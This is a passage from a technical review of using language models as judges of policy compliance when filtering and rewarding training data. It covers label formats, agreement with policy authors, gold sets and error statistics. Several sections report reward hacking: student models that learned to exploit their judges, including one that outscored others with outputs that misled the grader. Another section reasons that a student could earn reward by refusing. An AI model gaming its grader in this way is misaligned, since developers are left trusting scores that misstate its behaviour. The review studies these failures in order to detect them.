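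When the researchers kept 50% of the data, students trained on data selected with 1-to-5 or 0-to-100 scores beat students trained on random data according to all four judges. No format reliably beat another. The yes-or-no students trailed the 1-to-5 students in all 12 comparisons, but the margins were small and the comparisons reused the same students. The experiment could reliably detect only differences in win rate of about 3 to 5 percentage points or more, so one format could still have a modest advantage.

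The formats selected very different data. At the 10% level, two formats' selections shared on average only 2% of their combined examples. Many different selections were apparently good enough for general quality. That may not hold for a policy, because the student's training data can include only a few dozen examples of an exception.

### Matching the format to the use

Most of this evidence is about general quality. Gondara and colleagues asked about helpfulness, correctness, completeness and clarity, and Landesberg's reference scores also measured overall quality. Tripathi and colleagues' formatting test comes closest to measuring policy compliance, but its rules had no exceptions. The recommendations below are therefore based partly on what each label format can express.

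| Use of the judge | Suitable label | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Discarding violations | Yes, no or unsure for each serious clause | Review the "unsure" cases by clause |
| Ranking compliant candidates | Expected score or pairwise choice | Rank within each prompt and count ties |
| Making preference pairs | Pairwise choice with a tie option | Check separately whether each response complies |
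| Reward in reinforcement learning | Soft score, with a separate check for violations | Watch for rewards that rise only because the judge is more confident |

Running the yes-or-no check first also saves money. Comparing every pair among 16 candidates in both orders takes 240 calls. If the check leaves six candidates, the total is 46 calls, with 16 for the check and 30 for the comparisons.

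## How often judges agree with the people who wrote the policy

A label is correct only if it matches what the policy's writers meant. Most studies don't check this and instead report that a judge agrees with "humans" or with another model.

### Four comparisons

| Whose verdicts the judge matches | What a match suggests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's authors | The judge applies the policy as they meant it | Cases the authors didn't label |
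| Trained annotators | The judge reads the text as a careful outsider would | Anything the authors meant but didn't write down |
| Crowd workers | The judge shares common opinion, or a quick reading of the rules | Clauses that go against common opinion |
| Another model | The verdict doesn't depend much on the choice of judge | Misreadings that both models share |

Only the first comparison measures the authors' intent directly. The dose clause lets the assistant repeat "what the user says their doctor prescribed". Suppose its authors were thinking of current prescriptions, and a user quotes a dose from five years ago. Trained annotators and models would probably all pass an answer that repeats the old dose, because the text allows it, but the authors would fail it. Crowd workers can depart from even a simple intent, as Anthropic found when its workers rewarded evasive replies that the researchers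 didn't want.

How lenient a judge looks can depend on whose labels it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the study's author and two clinicians labeled the same 50 answers against one criterion, without seeing any model's verdict. The author rated 54% of the answers appropriate, one clinician 52%, and the other 70%. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. Compared with the other clinician instead, they would have looked 18 percentage points less lenient.

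Agreement between models is the easiest of the four to measure and the weakest evidence. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports that three judges agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did, but no judge's correlation with the human ranking exceeded 0.33. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two frontier models gave identical labels to 67 of 90 items, for a kappa of 0.60, three times the kappa for the two human annotators. When people agree that little, their labels can't be used as the correct answers for testing a judge, so the paper proposes measuring agreement between people first. The 91% agreement between GLM-5.2 and GPT-6 Sol, described earlier, is also agreement between models.

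Many studies use few or no human experts to validate the judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies used none, and that the median number of experts was three.

### Building a gold set

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes an early method of clarifying a policy by comparing GPT-4's labels with those of policy experts. The experts label a small set of examples, and GPT-4 reads the policy and labels the same examples without seeing their answers. Where the labels differ, the experts can ask GPT-4 for its reasoning, look for ambiguity in the policy and clarify the text. They repeat this until they are satisfied. OpenAI wrote that the process cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

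The Decoder's *Content moderation might undergo a rapid transformation with GPT-4* reports that OpenAI found GPT-4 performed about as well as lightly trained moderators but worse than well-trained ones in every area tested, though often by a small margin.

The experts in OpenAI's loop keep revising against the same examples, so they can end up with a policy or prompt that works on those examples but not on others. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gives an example from a different task, checking whether generated text is faithful to its source data. The researchers labeled 540 outputs themselves, then adjusted the judge's prompt while testing it with DeepSeek. DeepSeek reached a weighted kappa (an agreement score that treats near misses as smaller errors) of 0.555 on those outputs, but only 0.350 on 108 held-back outputs. Kimi, another model, scored 0.712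 on the first set and 0.711 on the held-back set with the same prompt. Without the held-back set, the researchers would have overestimated DeepSeek and had less reason to choose Kimi.

A gold set also needs enough examples of each clause. In the earlier batch of 1,000 candidates, 50 depended on the dose carve-out, so a random sample of 200 would include about 10 of them. A developer can instead sample each clause separately and take extra cases for rare exceptions, including cases just inside and just outside each one. If the batch has too few, the policy's writers can make more by changing one fact, such as whose doctor prescribed the dose.

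Oversampling carve-out cases distorts the judge's overall accuracy, so the developer has to weight the results by how common each kind of case is. Suppose the gold set has 50 carve-out cases and 150 others, and the judge is right on 30 of the carve-out cases and 147 of the others. Its accuracy on the gold set is 88.5%. But carve-out cases make up only 5% of the real candidates, so its expected accuracy on real candidates is 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 98% = 96.1%. To decide what to fix, the developer needs the separate accuracy on carve-out cases, which is 60%.

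The labelers should work independently of each other and follow the same written instructions as the judge. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the experts used the same codebook as the judge's prompt, so a disagreement couldn't come from different instructions. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two annotators labeled 741 items without conferring and wrote a one-line reason for each.

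Written explanations of verdicts take time, but they show when two people reached the same verdict for different reasons, and they help the developer group the judge's errors. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) compared a judge with a human annotator who used the same guide. They agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.685, and many of the disagreements fell at three boundaries between categories. The boundary between claims inferred from the supplied text and claims recalled from elsewhere accounted for 88 cases. A developer who finds a pattern like that can fix one definition instead of correcting 88 labels.

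Policy authors rarely have time to label everything. *GeopoliticalQA* (2026) divided the labeling in a way that would suit them. Three analysts each rated about 150 items, including 100 that all three rated and about 50 that no one else did. This covered 250 items and measured human agreement on 100 of them. A policy team could have its authors and trained annotators label the same shared items, to check how closely the annotators follow the authors' intent before they label the rest alone.

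The gold set should also cover the pipeline's final decision. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that a pipeline can get most of its small decisions right and still combine them wrongly. Its raters therefore checked the final labels, and it reports agreement separately for the first author, the volunteers and two AI models. For a checklist filter, the gold set should label both the answer on each clause and whether the example belongs in the training set.

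A gold set can't be replaced by checking how often a judge's verdicts flip under rewording, or by computing a reliability statistic from the judge's own verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that one judge with one prompt provides no variation between judges, so such a statistic can seem to describe the judge when it actually describes the batch of responses.

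### When 95% agreement hides missed violations

Violations are often rare, so a judge can agree with the policy writers on almost every example while missing most of the violations. Suppose the writers label 1,000 examples and find 50 violations. The table compares three invented judges on these examples.

| Judge | Violations caught (of 50) | Compliant examples failed (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa | Violations among kept |
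|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 5.0% |
| Judge 1 | 10 | 10 | 95% | 0.26 | 4.1% |
| Judge 2 | 45 | 45 | 95% | 0.62 | 0.5% |

Judge 1 agrees with the policy writers on 95% of the examples, the same rate as Judge 2, but it misses four in five violations and so barely cleans the data. Judge 1 fails 2% of the examples and the writers fail 5%, so they would agree 93.2% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26.

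Comparing judges only by overall agreement can favor one that misses most of the examples people flag. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could replace people in checking sentence pairs for a grammar benchmark. A panel of models agreed with the human majority on 94.9% of pairs but found only 11% of the pairs that people had flagged. A single person found 47% of them, though their overall agreement was lower, at 86.9%.

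In one test in *CheckerBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 matched the majority of three human annotators on 95 of 100 items about software-checking tools. It marked as positive 21 of the 23 items that people had marked positive, and wrongly marked three others. Agreement remains high after correcting for chance, with a kappa of 0.86. Readers can calculate this because the paper reports the numbers of true and false positives and negatives, which every validation study could do in one line.

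Kappa depends partly on how common violations are. A judge that catches 90% of violations and wrongly fails 5% of compliant examples has a kappa of 0.82 if 20% of the examples are violations, 0.61 if 5% are, and 0.25 if 1% are. Kappas from different clauses or batches therefore aren't comparable unless violations are about equally common in them. Some researchers also report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is less sensitive to this. For a filter, the miss rate and false-reject rate on each clause are more useful than either coefficient.

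Those two rates also show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, the judge wrongly accepted 84 of the items on which both annotators agreed and wrongly rejected 9. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), one judge missed 23 behaviors that most human raters had identified and wrongly flagged 3, while another missed 22 and wrongly flagged 1. MagicSchool's evaluators were too strict before their designers adjusted them, so a developer can't assume that judges generally err in one direction.

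### Judges applying published behavior policies

The researchers who labeled 518 responses for OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards came close to measuring agreement with the people who wrote the policy. Outside researchers usually can't measure it because they have access to the published policy but not to its writers.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models on published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 prompts for each rule. The judge was given one rule with examples of good and bad answers, then returned true or false. In the main measure, each developer's own model both wrote the answers and judged them. By that measure, Anthropic's model followed its company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76%, and Google's 64%.

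A company's model may misread a rule its policy team wrote, and may do so in the same way when it answers and when it judges. Ahmed and colleagues describe a set of verdicts they think were wrong. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm told the assistant to try to prevent the harm, but also to acknowledge its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. The judges failed answers that explained how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the judges followed the rule's narrow wording over its spirit, and that the rule needs better wording. They are probably right, but the people who wrote the rule may have wanted the assistant to avoid step-by-step medical instructions, in which case the judges read it correctly.

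The judges had less trouble with a rule that refusals should be about one sentence long and never preachy, which Ahmed and colleagues found straightforward to evaluate. In their example, all the judges passed a short refusal and failed two longer ones.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) measured how much judges differ when they read the whole policy. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received OpenAI's full Model Spec and marked 5,000 responses by OpenAI models as compliant, noncompliant or ambiguous. Claude marked 48.1% as noncompliant or ambiguous, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini.

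Pairs of the three judges agreed on 68% to 77% of responses, and a version of kappa for three raters was 0.42. When three judges split on a yes-or-no question, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so the judges must have split on about 42% of responses. If each response has one correct verdict, at least one judge was wrong in every split, and the judges' average error rate was at least 14%.

The rule for combining votes therefore greatly affects how many responses are flagged. Among the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, a majority of judges flagged all five models' responses 9.7% of the time. When one judge's flag was enough, the figure was 49.4%. Zhang and colleagues designed the scenarios to force a choice between two values, so judges would probably split less often on ordinary training candidates.

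In one case, a user asked a model to use slang and emojis to rewrite their great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust, and the model declined. Gemini passed the refusal because the Model Spec lets the assistant push back politely when a request runs against the user's interests. Claude failed it, citing an exception that lets the assistant transform text the user supplies. Both passages are in the Model Spec, and the judges disagreed about which one applied.

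Each of these judges fails some examples that another passes, so a stricter or more lenient threshold wouldn't reconcile them. Claude failed a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request, while o3 passed it. But o3 failed an educational explanation of loan decisions because it had no disclaimer about financial advice, and Claude passed it. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights.

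All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues accept the verdict that this was a violation, partly by analogy with the Model Spec's example of a tobacco company's business plan. Other readers might dispute that, because a business plan needn't make any false claims and an essay like this one almost certainly would. OpenAI's writers, unlike another panel of judges, could say whether they meant the example to cover such an essay.

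Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, found that judges agree much more on how models rank in following a policy than on how closely each model follows it. They rescored stored responses with three judges from different companies. The share of GPT-4o's answers that broke a hard rule in the Model Spec was 35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5%, depending on the judge, but the judges ranked the models almost identically. That consistency is enough for comparing models, but a filter has to decide about each example, and the strictest judge would discard nearly twice as many of GPT-4o's answers as the most lenient.

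Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answers, from 84% for the Claude models to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rhodes and Singer think weaker models give more borderline answers. If so, developers should check the judge again when they switch generating models.

Their human check covered an earlier step, the extraction of rules. One domain expert reviewed 60 extracted rules to determine whether each applied to an AI assistant, and agreed with 94.4% of those that the method had kept from the companies' specifications. With so few items, that must mean 17 of 18. The expert's notes also showed that extraction tended to drop qualifiers, which makes a rule easier to break and inflates the measured violations. Labelers working on a gold set built from extracted rules should therefore see the original clause for each rule.

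### When the text allows more than one verdict

He et al. call this problem *interpretive ambiguity*. They gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator, with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as its rules. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown during a deadly epidemic, a couple asked to go to the lobby, and GPT-4 decided to lock them in. The first law forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm through inaction, so it supports both locking the doors and opening them.

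One way to handle such cases is to clarify the policy. He et al. tested two changes, rewriting the rules and adding instructions for interpreting them, on 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations. Both made a panel of models more consistent. They measured consistency by the entropy of the verdicts, which is zero whenever every model agrees, even on a reading that the policy's writers never intended.

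In *Agreement Without Alignment*, an editor model rewrote the criteria that five judges disagreed about most. The judges then agreed more with one another, but not with people. The gain was clear on only one of three datasets, a set of news summaries, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, rose by 0.069 between judges. Rewriting an equal number of other criteria had almost no effect, so the method had identified the wording that divided the judges.

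The editor saw the judges' disagreements but no human labels, which is probably why agreement with people didn't rise. It could choose a reading and state it clearly, but it couldn't find out which reading people had in mind. In OpenAI's 2023 process, policy experts clarify the policy, and they can draw on what they intended. He et al. note that courts can use earlier rulings and records of how a law came about, while the makers of AI constitutions leave no comparable record of what they meant. A gold set with the policy writers' reasons would partly provide one.

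The other reply is to accept that some cases have several defensible verdicts and to record them all. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) argues generally that variation among human labels isn't necessarily noise to remove. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines what this means for choosing a judge. Studies usually make each person pick one answer (*forced choice*), but they can instead ask for every answer the person considers reasonable (a *response set*).

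Forcing policy writers to choose a verdict can favor the wrong judge. Suppose a gold set has 60 clear cases and 40 in which the writers would accept either verdict, but they mark all 40 as failing out of caution because they have to choose.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear cases right (of 60) | 57 | 51 |
| Open cases that match the forced choice (of 40) | 10 | 36 |
| Agreement with forced choices | 67% | 87% |
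| Agreement with response sets | 97% | 91% |

Judge 2 scores higher under forced choice only because it tends to fail doubtful cases, as the policy writers do. It makes three times as many errors on the cases that have a right answer. The final version of the study, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, found that forced-choice validation selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

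Whether to clarify the policy or keep several labels depends on who disagrees. If the authors agree with one another but trained annotators don't, the text fails to convey what the authors meant, and they should rewrite it. If the authors disagree among themselves, they need to decide what they want before rewriting it. They may decide that either verdict is fine, which is plausible for a clause about warmth or humor. In that case, the accurate label is a response set that includes both verdicts, and the judge shouldn't lose credit for either.

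For a serious prohibition, clarifying the policy seems better than recording how raters disagree. A filter has to keep or discard each example, and knowing that 60% of raters would pass an answer doesn't determine whether the company wants its assistant to give it. The policy's writers have the authority to decide that, unlike researchers who study how people use words. If the writers want doubtful cases to fail, they can say so in the policy, and every judge should then fail them. However, He and colleagues point out that precise rules adapt less easily to new situations, so writers who try to settle every case in advance may end up with a longer policy that fits unexpected cases badly.

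### How few labels can pick the wrong judge

Labels from policy authors are expensive, but a few dozen are too few to choose reliably between judges of similar accuracy. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and another 85%, and their errors are independent. On 25 examples labeled by policy authors, the worse judge scores higher 22% of the time, and the two tie another 15% of the time. The worse judge scores higher about 12% of the time with 100 examples and about 1% of the time with 400. Judges usually share some errors, which makes the comparison somewhat more reliable than in this calculation, because an example that both get wrong doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

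These numbers apply to each clause separately. A gold set of 400 cases might include only 20 about the dose carve-out. The full set could be enough to show which judge is better overall, but those 20 cases would provide very little evidence about which one applies the carve-out correctly.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends 30 or more human labels for each condition, and never fewer than 15. Those numbers are for correcting a judge's average score, which is easier than choosing between two similar judges. When the same items appear in every condition, the paper also recommends that people label the same ones in each.

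Shared items matter just as much when comparing judges. If a developer tests one judge on items labeled by the stricter clinician in the medical study and another on items labeled by the more lenient one, a difference of several points between the judges could come entirely from the clinicians, who accepted 52% and 70% of the same answers. If the clinicians labeled only a few of the same items, the developer can't estimate their difference in strictness well enough to correct for it.

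Some methods try to make better use of a small number of labels. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, developed one for old programming languages such as COBOL, which have few remaining experts. They warn that skipping validation can make an organization's evaluation circular, with unverified judges approving other models' outputs.

*Metric Match* (2026) uses labels from models to choose a representative subset of items for people to label. Compared with choosing items at random, this cut the error in the estimated reliability of a judge by 18.7% on average. It also reduced the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy by 32.5%, so about 100 labels would be enough where random selection needs 150. However, the method uses agreement among models to decide which items are representative. If every model misreads the dose exception in the same way, their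 labels will not show that those items are important. A developer who uses the method should therefore still reserve some of the policy writers' time for a fixed number of cases on each exception.

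## Training experiments on which judging errors reach the student model

Gold labels show how often a judge is wrong, but not how its errors affect the student model. That effect depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic.

### Random and systematic errors

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, calls an error *random* if, given the correct verdict, its probability doesn't depend on the prompt or response. An error is *systematic* if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A student model can learn to trigger systematic errors by producing that property, but it can't learn to trigger random ones because nothing it writes changes their probability.

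With random errors, the strength of the training signal is

J = 1 − m − r

where m is the miss rate and r is the false-reject rate. With the earlier rates of m = 0.1 and r = 0.05, compliant answers pass 95% of the time and violating ones 10% of the time, so J is 0.85. Random errors shrink this gap and slow the student's learning, but compliant answers still earn more on average as long as J is positive.

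The judge's J on a clause it misreads can differ greatly from its J on the rest of the policy. In the earlier example, the judge passed 24 of the 25 answers that repeated a prescribed dose and 20 of the 25 that recommended a new one, so J is 0.96 − 0.80 = 0.16 for that carve-out and 0.95 for all the other candidates. If the judge also overlooked the exception in most of the compliant cases and passed only 5 of the 25 repeated doses, J for the carve-out would fall to −0.60, and training would push the student toward recommending new doses. J for the whole policy would fall only from 0.85 to 0.83.

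Preference labels behave much the same way. If a tenth of the labels flip at random, the repeated dose still beats the new one in 90% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it higher. But if the judge prefers the new dose every time, the reward model learns the wrong rule, and more data only reinforces it.

Developers can correct for random flips if they know how common they are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a correction for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the student on labeled pairs without a separate reward model. If each label flips with probability ε, the corrected loss is

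[(1 − ε) × (loss with the given label) − ε × (loss with the label reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss with correct labels. But the formula assumes that the error rate ε is the same for all examples. If 5% of the labels are wrong and all concern one carve-out, the correction makes the student learn those wrong labels slightly more strongly. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that labeling errors are typically more common on complex or ambiguous prompts, while most existing corrections assume more uniform error rates.

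### Flipping preference labels on purpose

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two kinds of error most directly. The researchers trained a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on human preference data after flipping some of the labels, chosen either at random or based on the length of the responses. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the better response higher, where guessing would give 50%.

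| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | DPO, length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels by length lowered the score more than flipping 40% at random. The length-dependent results don't fall steadily, so differences of two or three points may be chance, but the drop of nearly 12 points at 10% is much larger. Two training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels did better with 10% length-dependent flips, scoring 62.1% and 63.3%, but fell to 44.9% and 52.0% at 40%.

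Random errors also aren't harmless. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on preference data after researchers randomly swapped up to half of the labels. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine check would probably miss. The gap between the scores of better and worse responses was more sensitive, halving when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for a larger one.

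The scores' correlation with response length also rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 with half the labels swapped, which left the labels with no information. So a reward model trained on useless labels tends to rank responses by length rather than at random. If a judge is very noisy on a difficult clause, the reward model may rely on length there too, even if the judge has no length bias.

Some systematic errors do little damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that systematically shifting the ratings had almost no effect on reward models trained on graded preferences. This is presumably because a uniform shift mostly preserves which response is better. Random errors in 25% of the labels did moderate harm, and fully random labels left the model at about chance. A judge that is slightly too strict about everything may therefore produce usable preference pairs, but it would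 still discard too many examples if used as a filter with a fixed threshold.

A small bias can matter if it is consistent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers a bias that moves the preference for one response from 50% to 53%, which adds ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, to the difference in reward. The shift is trivial for one pair, but if the same feature gains 0.12 across a class of prompts, reinforcement learning consistently pushes the model to produce more of it. This is an argument about human raters, not an experiment, but the same arithmetic applies to a model judge.

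### Errors in the reward

In reinforcement learning, the student can search for answers that the judge overrates. Most experiments on this use tasks with checkable answers, so researchers know exactly which rewards are wrong.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers flipped some of the test results used to train student models to write code. Training still worked despite many of these errors. But the researchers drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the students had no consistent mistake to exploit, and they caution that the controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

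In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026) trained student models on arithmetic problems with a grader that made persistent errors. When the grader consistently rejected certain correct answers, the effect was similar to that of random errors. When it consistently accepted certain wrong answers, some students stopped improving early and others collapsed. The outcome depended on the pattern of errors rather than the overall error rate, so a developer who knows only that a judge is 95% accurate can't predict which outcome to expect.

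Consistent false rejects were fairly harmless in these experiments, but that may not hold for behavior policies. An arithmetic problem has a right answer, so a student that loses credit for some right answers can't earn more by switching to another kind of answer. Under the dose clause, a refusal also complies. If the judge always fails responses that repeat a dose and passes refusals, the student can earn full reward by refusing, and the reward won't teach it what the carve-out permits. No experiment here tests this, but it follows from the way the reward works.

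### Training students with reasoning and non-reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the effects of using a trained model as the judge on tasks with no checkable answer. Their reference judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9 under a prompt with rules about following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. They then trained smaller judges, all based on Qwen3 models, on those scores.

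The non-reasoning judges learned to give a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning and scores, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's. Each small judge then supplied the reward for training three student models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The reference judge scored the trained students' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

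All the students trained with non-reasoning judges ended up exploiting them. Most eventually earned close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them. Their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent the fall either.

Students trained with the reasoning judges also earned nearly full marks from their own judge, but their reference scores kept rising. Progress was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then sped up sharply.

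Agreement with the reference judge would not have predicted this difference:

| Judge | Agreement with the reference (alpha) | Students' reference scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, without imitation of the reference's reasoning | 0.860 | Stayed low or fell |
| Reasoning, 4B | 0.859 | Reached high levels |
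| Reasoning, 8B | 0.893 | Reached high levels |

The judge with the highest agreement in the table produced students that exploited it. The 4B reasoning judge had lower agreement than either non-reasoning judge, yet its students did much better when measured by the reference. This is probably because agreement tests cover ordinary responses, while a student in training keeps producing unusual ones until some score well.

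Liu and colleagues trained 8B judges to imitate reasoning of three lengths, averaging about 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and students generally did better with judges that reasoned longer. Judges that compared pairs of responses showed the same difference between reasoning and non-reasoning judges, but training students with them took about six times as long.

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the best-scoring students and found that it consistently earned its high reference scores with outputs that misled the judge, rather than by answering well. They rewrote the reference judge's prompt several times but could not prevent this. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judges the Arena-Hard benchmark. The student, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% on creative writing in that benchmark, ahead of Gemini 2.5.

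The experiment shows that reasoning judges make students better at satisfying the reference judge, but not that they make students behave better. Imitating the reference judge's reasoning was essential to the result, and may have passed on that judge's weaknesses along with its standards. A developer who looked only at the reference scores and the benchmark would have concluded that training had gone very well.

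### SpecAlign

The students in that experiment learned from general quality scores. In *Specalign*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained students to follow written behavior rules. They made ten small policies by sampling 8 to 13 rules for each from OpenAI's Model Spec. For each policy, one model wrote prompts designed to provoke a violation, another answered them, and a judge decided whether each answer broke any rule.

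If the judge finds a violation in an answer, that answer becomes the rejected half of a preference pair. The model being trained then answers the same prompt with the rules provided, and its answer becomes the preferred half. If the judge finds no violation, the attempt continues for up to five rounds and ends without a pair if the judge never finds one.

In this design, a missed violation only reduces the amount of training data, because the answer is never added as a bad example. A false alarm does more harm. If the judge overlooks the dose exception, for example, the student learns to avoid an answer that correctly repeats the prescribed dose. The published procedure also doesn't have the judge check the preferred answer, so the student can learn to imitate an answer that breaks a rule.

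Mean compliance rose for all three students:

| Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.83 | 0.92 |

Every student's compliance improved on all ten policies, by 0.02 to 0.23, with only 277 to 720 pairs per policy. Ordinary fine-tuning without the pairs did worse. The pairs seem to have taught the students something the evaluators rated as compliance.

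GPT-5.2 labeled the violations during data generation, and another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the finished students. If both misread a clause in the same way, the student learns the misreading and the evaluation counts it as an improvement. A shared misreading is more likely because both models come from OpenAI, although models from different companies often share errors too.

Wang and colleagues had two computer science PhD students, neither of whom wrote the rules, check GPT-4o-mini's compliance scores. The students agreed with the scores 96.9% of the time, but they were asked whether they agreed with a score they could already see, which tends to produce more agreement than labeling from scratch. The sample was probably 64 outputs, since the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/64.

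In a second check, the same kind of panel, two PhD students and GPT-5.2, judged whether the preferred answer in each preference pair complied and the rejected one broke the rules. All three raters agreed with one another 93.7% of the time, but the paper doesn't report how many pairs they found correct. The paper describes GPT-5.2 as independent of the judges used to generate the data, but its cost table lists GPT-5.2 as both of those judges.

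The results on overcaution are easier to trust, because the reviewers labeled those answers independently and still matched GPT-4o-mini about 95% of the time. After training, the students answered more harmless requests that looked harmful. On one test, Llama's score rose from 61% to between 76% and 83%, depending on the policy. Any false alarms from the judge didn't make these students refuse more in general, though they could still have affected a particular exception.

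### When the judge and the generator are related

Using the same model to generate examples and evaluate the student creates another kind of circularity. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that a judge tends to overrate students trained on its own outputs. They expect this leakage when the generator and judge are the same model, one is derived from the other, or both belong to the same model family.

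In their main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each student model on each set of answers, then had the same three models compare the resulting students. For a pair of judges, the leakage score is based on the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%. GPT-4o's figure is then 20% above the average of 50%. The leakage score is the average of that 20% and the corresponding figure for Gemini's student.

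| Judges compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Leakage was large in the two comparisons that involved Gemini and close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may give high scores to the same features. If so, replacing GPT-4o with Llama would not reveal the bias, even though the models come from different companies. Leakage also grew with the share of synthetic answers in the training data and was greater in smaller student models.

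These tests concern the evaluation of finished student models, not the filtering of their training data. Based on the results, a developer who generates examples with one model should have people evaluate the student, or at least use a judge whose preferences are known to differ from that model's.

A judge might also favor its own answers directly. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models for this in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. They used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. For each judge, they measured how often it chose its own answer whichever answer came first, then subtracted how often it did the same for an answer it had not written.

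Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. A model used as both generator and judge might therefore be too lenient with its own answers, or it might discard too many good ones.

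A score near zero may only mean that the judge chooses inconsistently. Llama-3.2-3B consistently chose its own answer in only 0.7% of pairs, and other models' answers just as rarely, which suggests that it could hardly make a consistent choice. The two answers in a pair may also have differed in quality, since human groupings matched the models' judgments of equal quality only 80% of the time on difficult cases.

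Having the judge pick a winner on each of five qualities and taking the majority reduced its bias toward itself by an average of 31.5% among the more biased models. The baseline scored each answer separately, so some of the improvement may come from comparing the answers directly. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's response style and later training also affect how much it favors itself.

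Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters scored identical stories differently, but favored stories from their own character or model family only slightly. If this holds for policy judging, developers should worry less about favoritism than about a character that makes the judge stricter or more lenient overall. The result is only suggestive, because stories have no rules to break.

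### How much the filter matters

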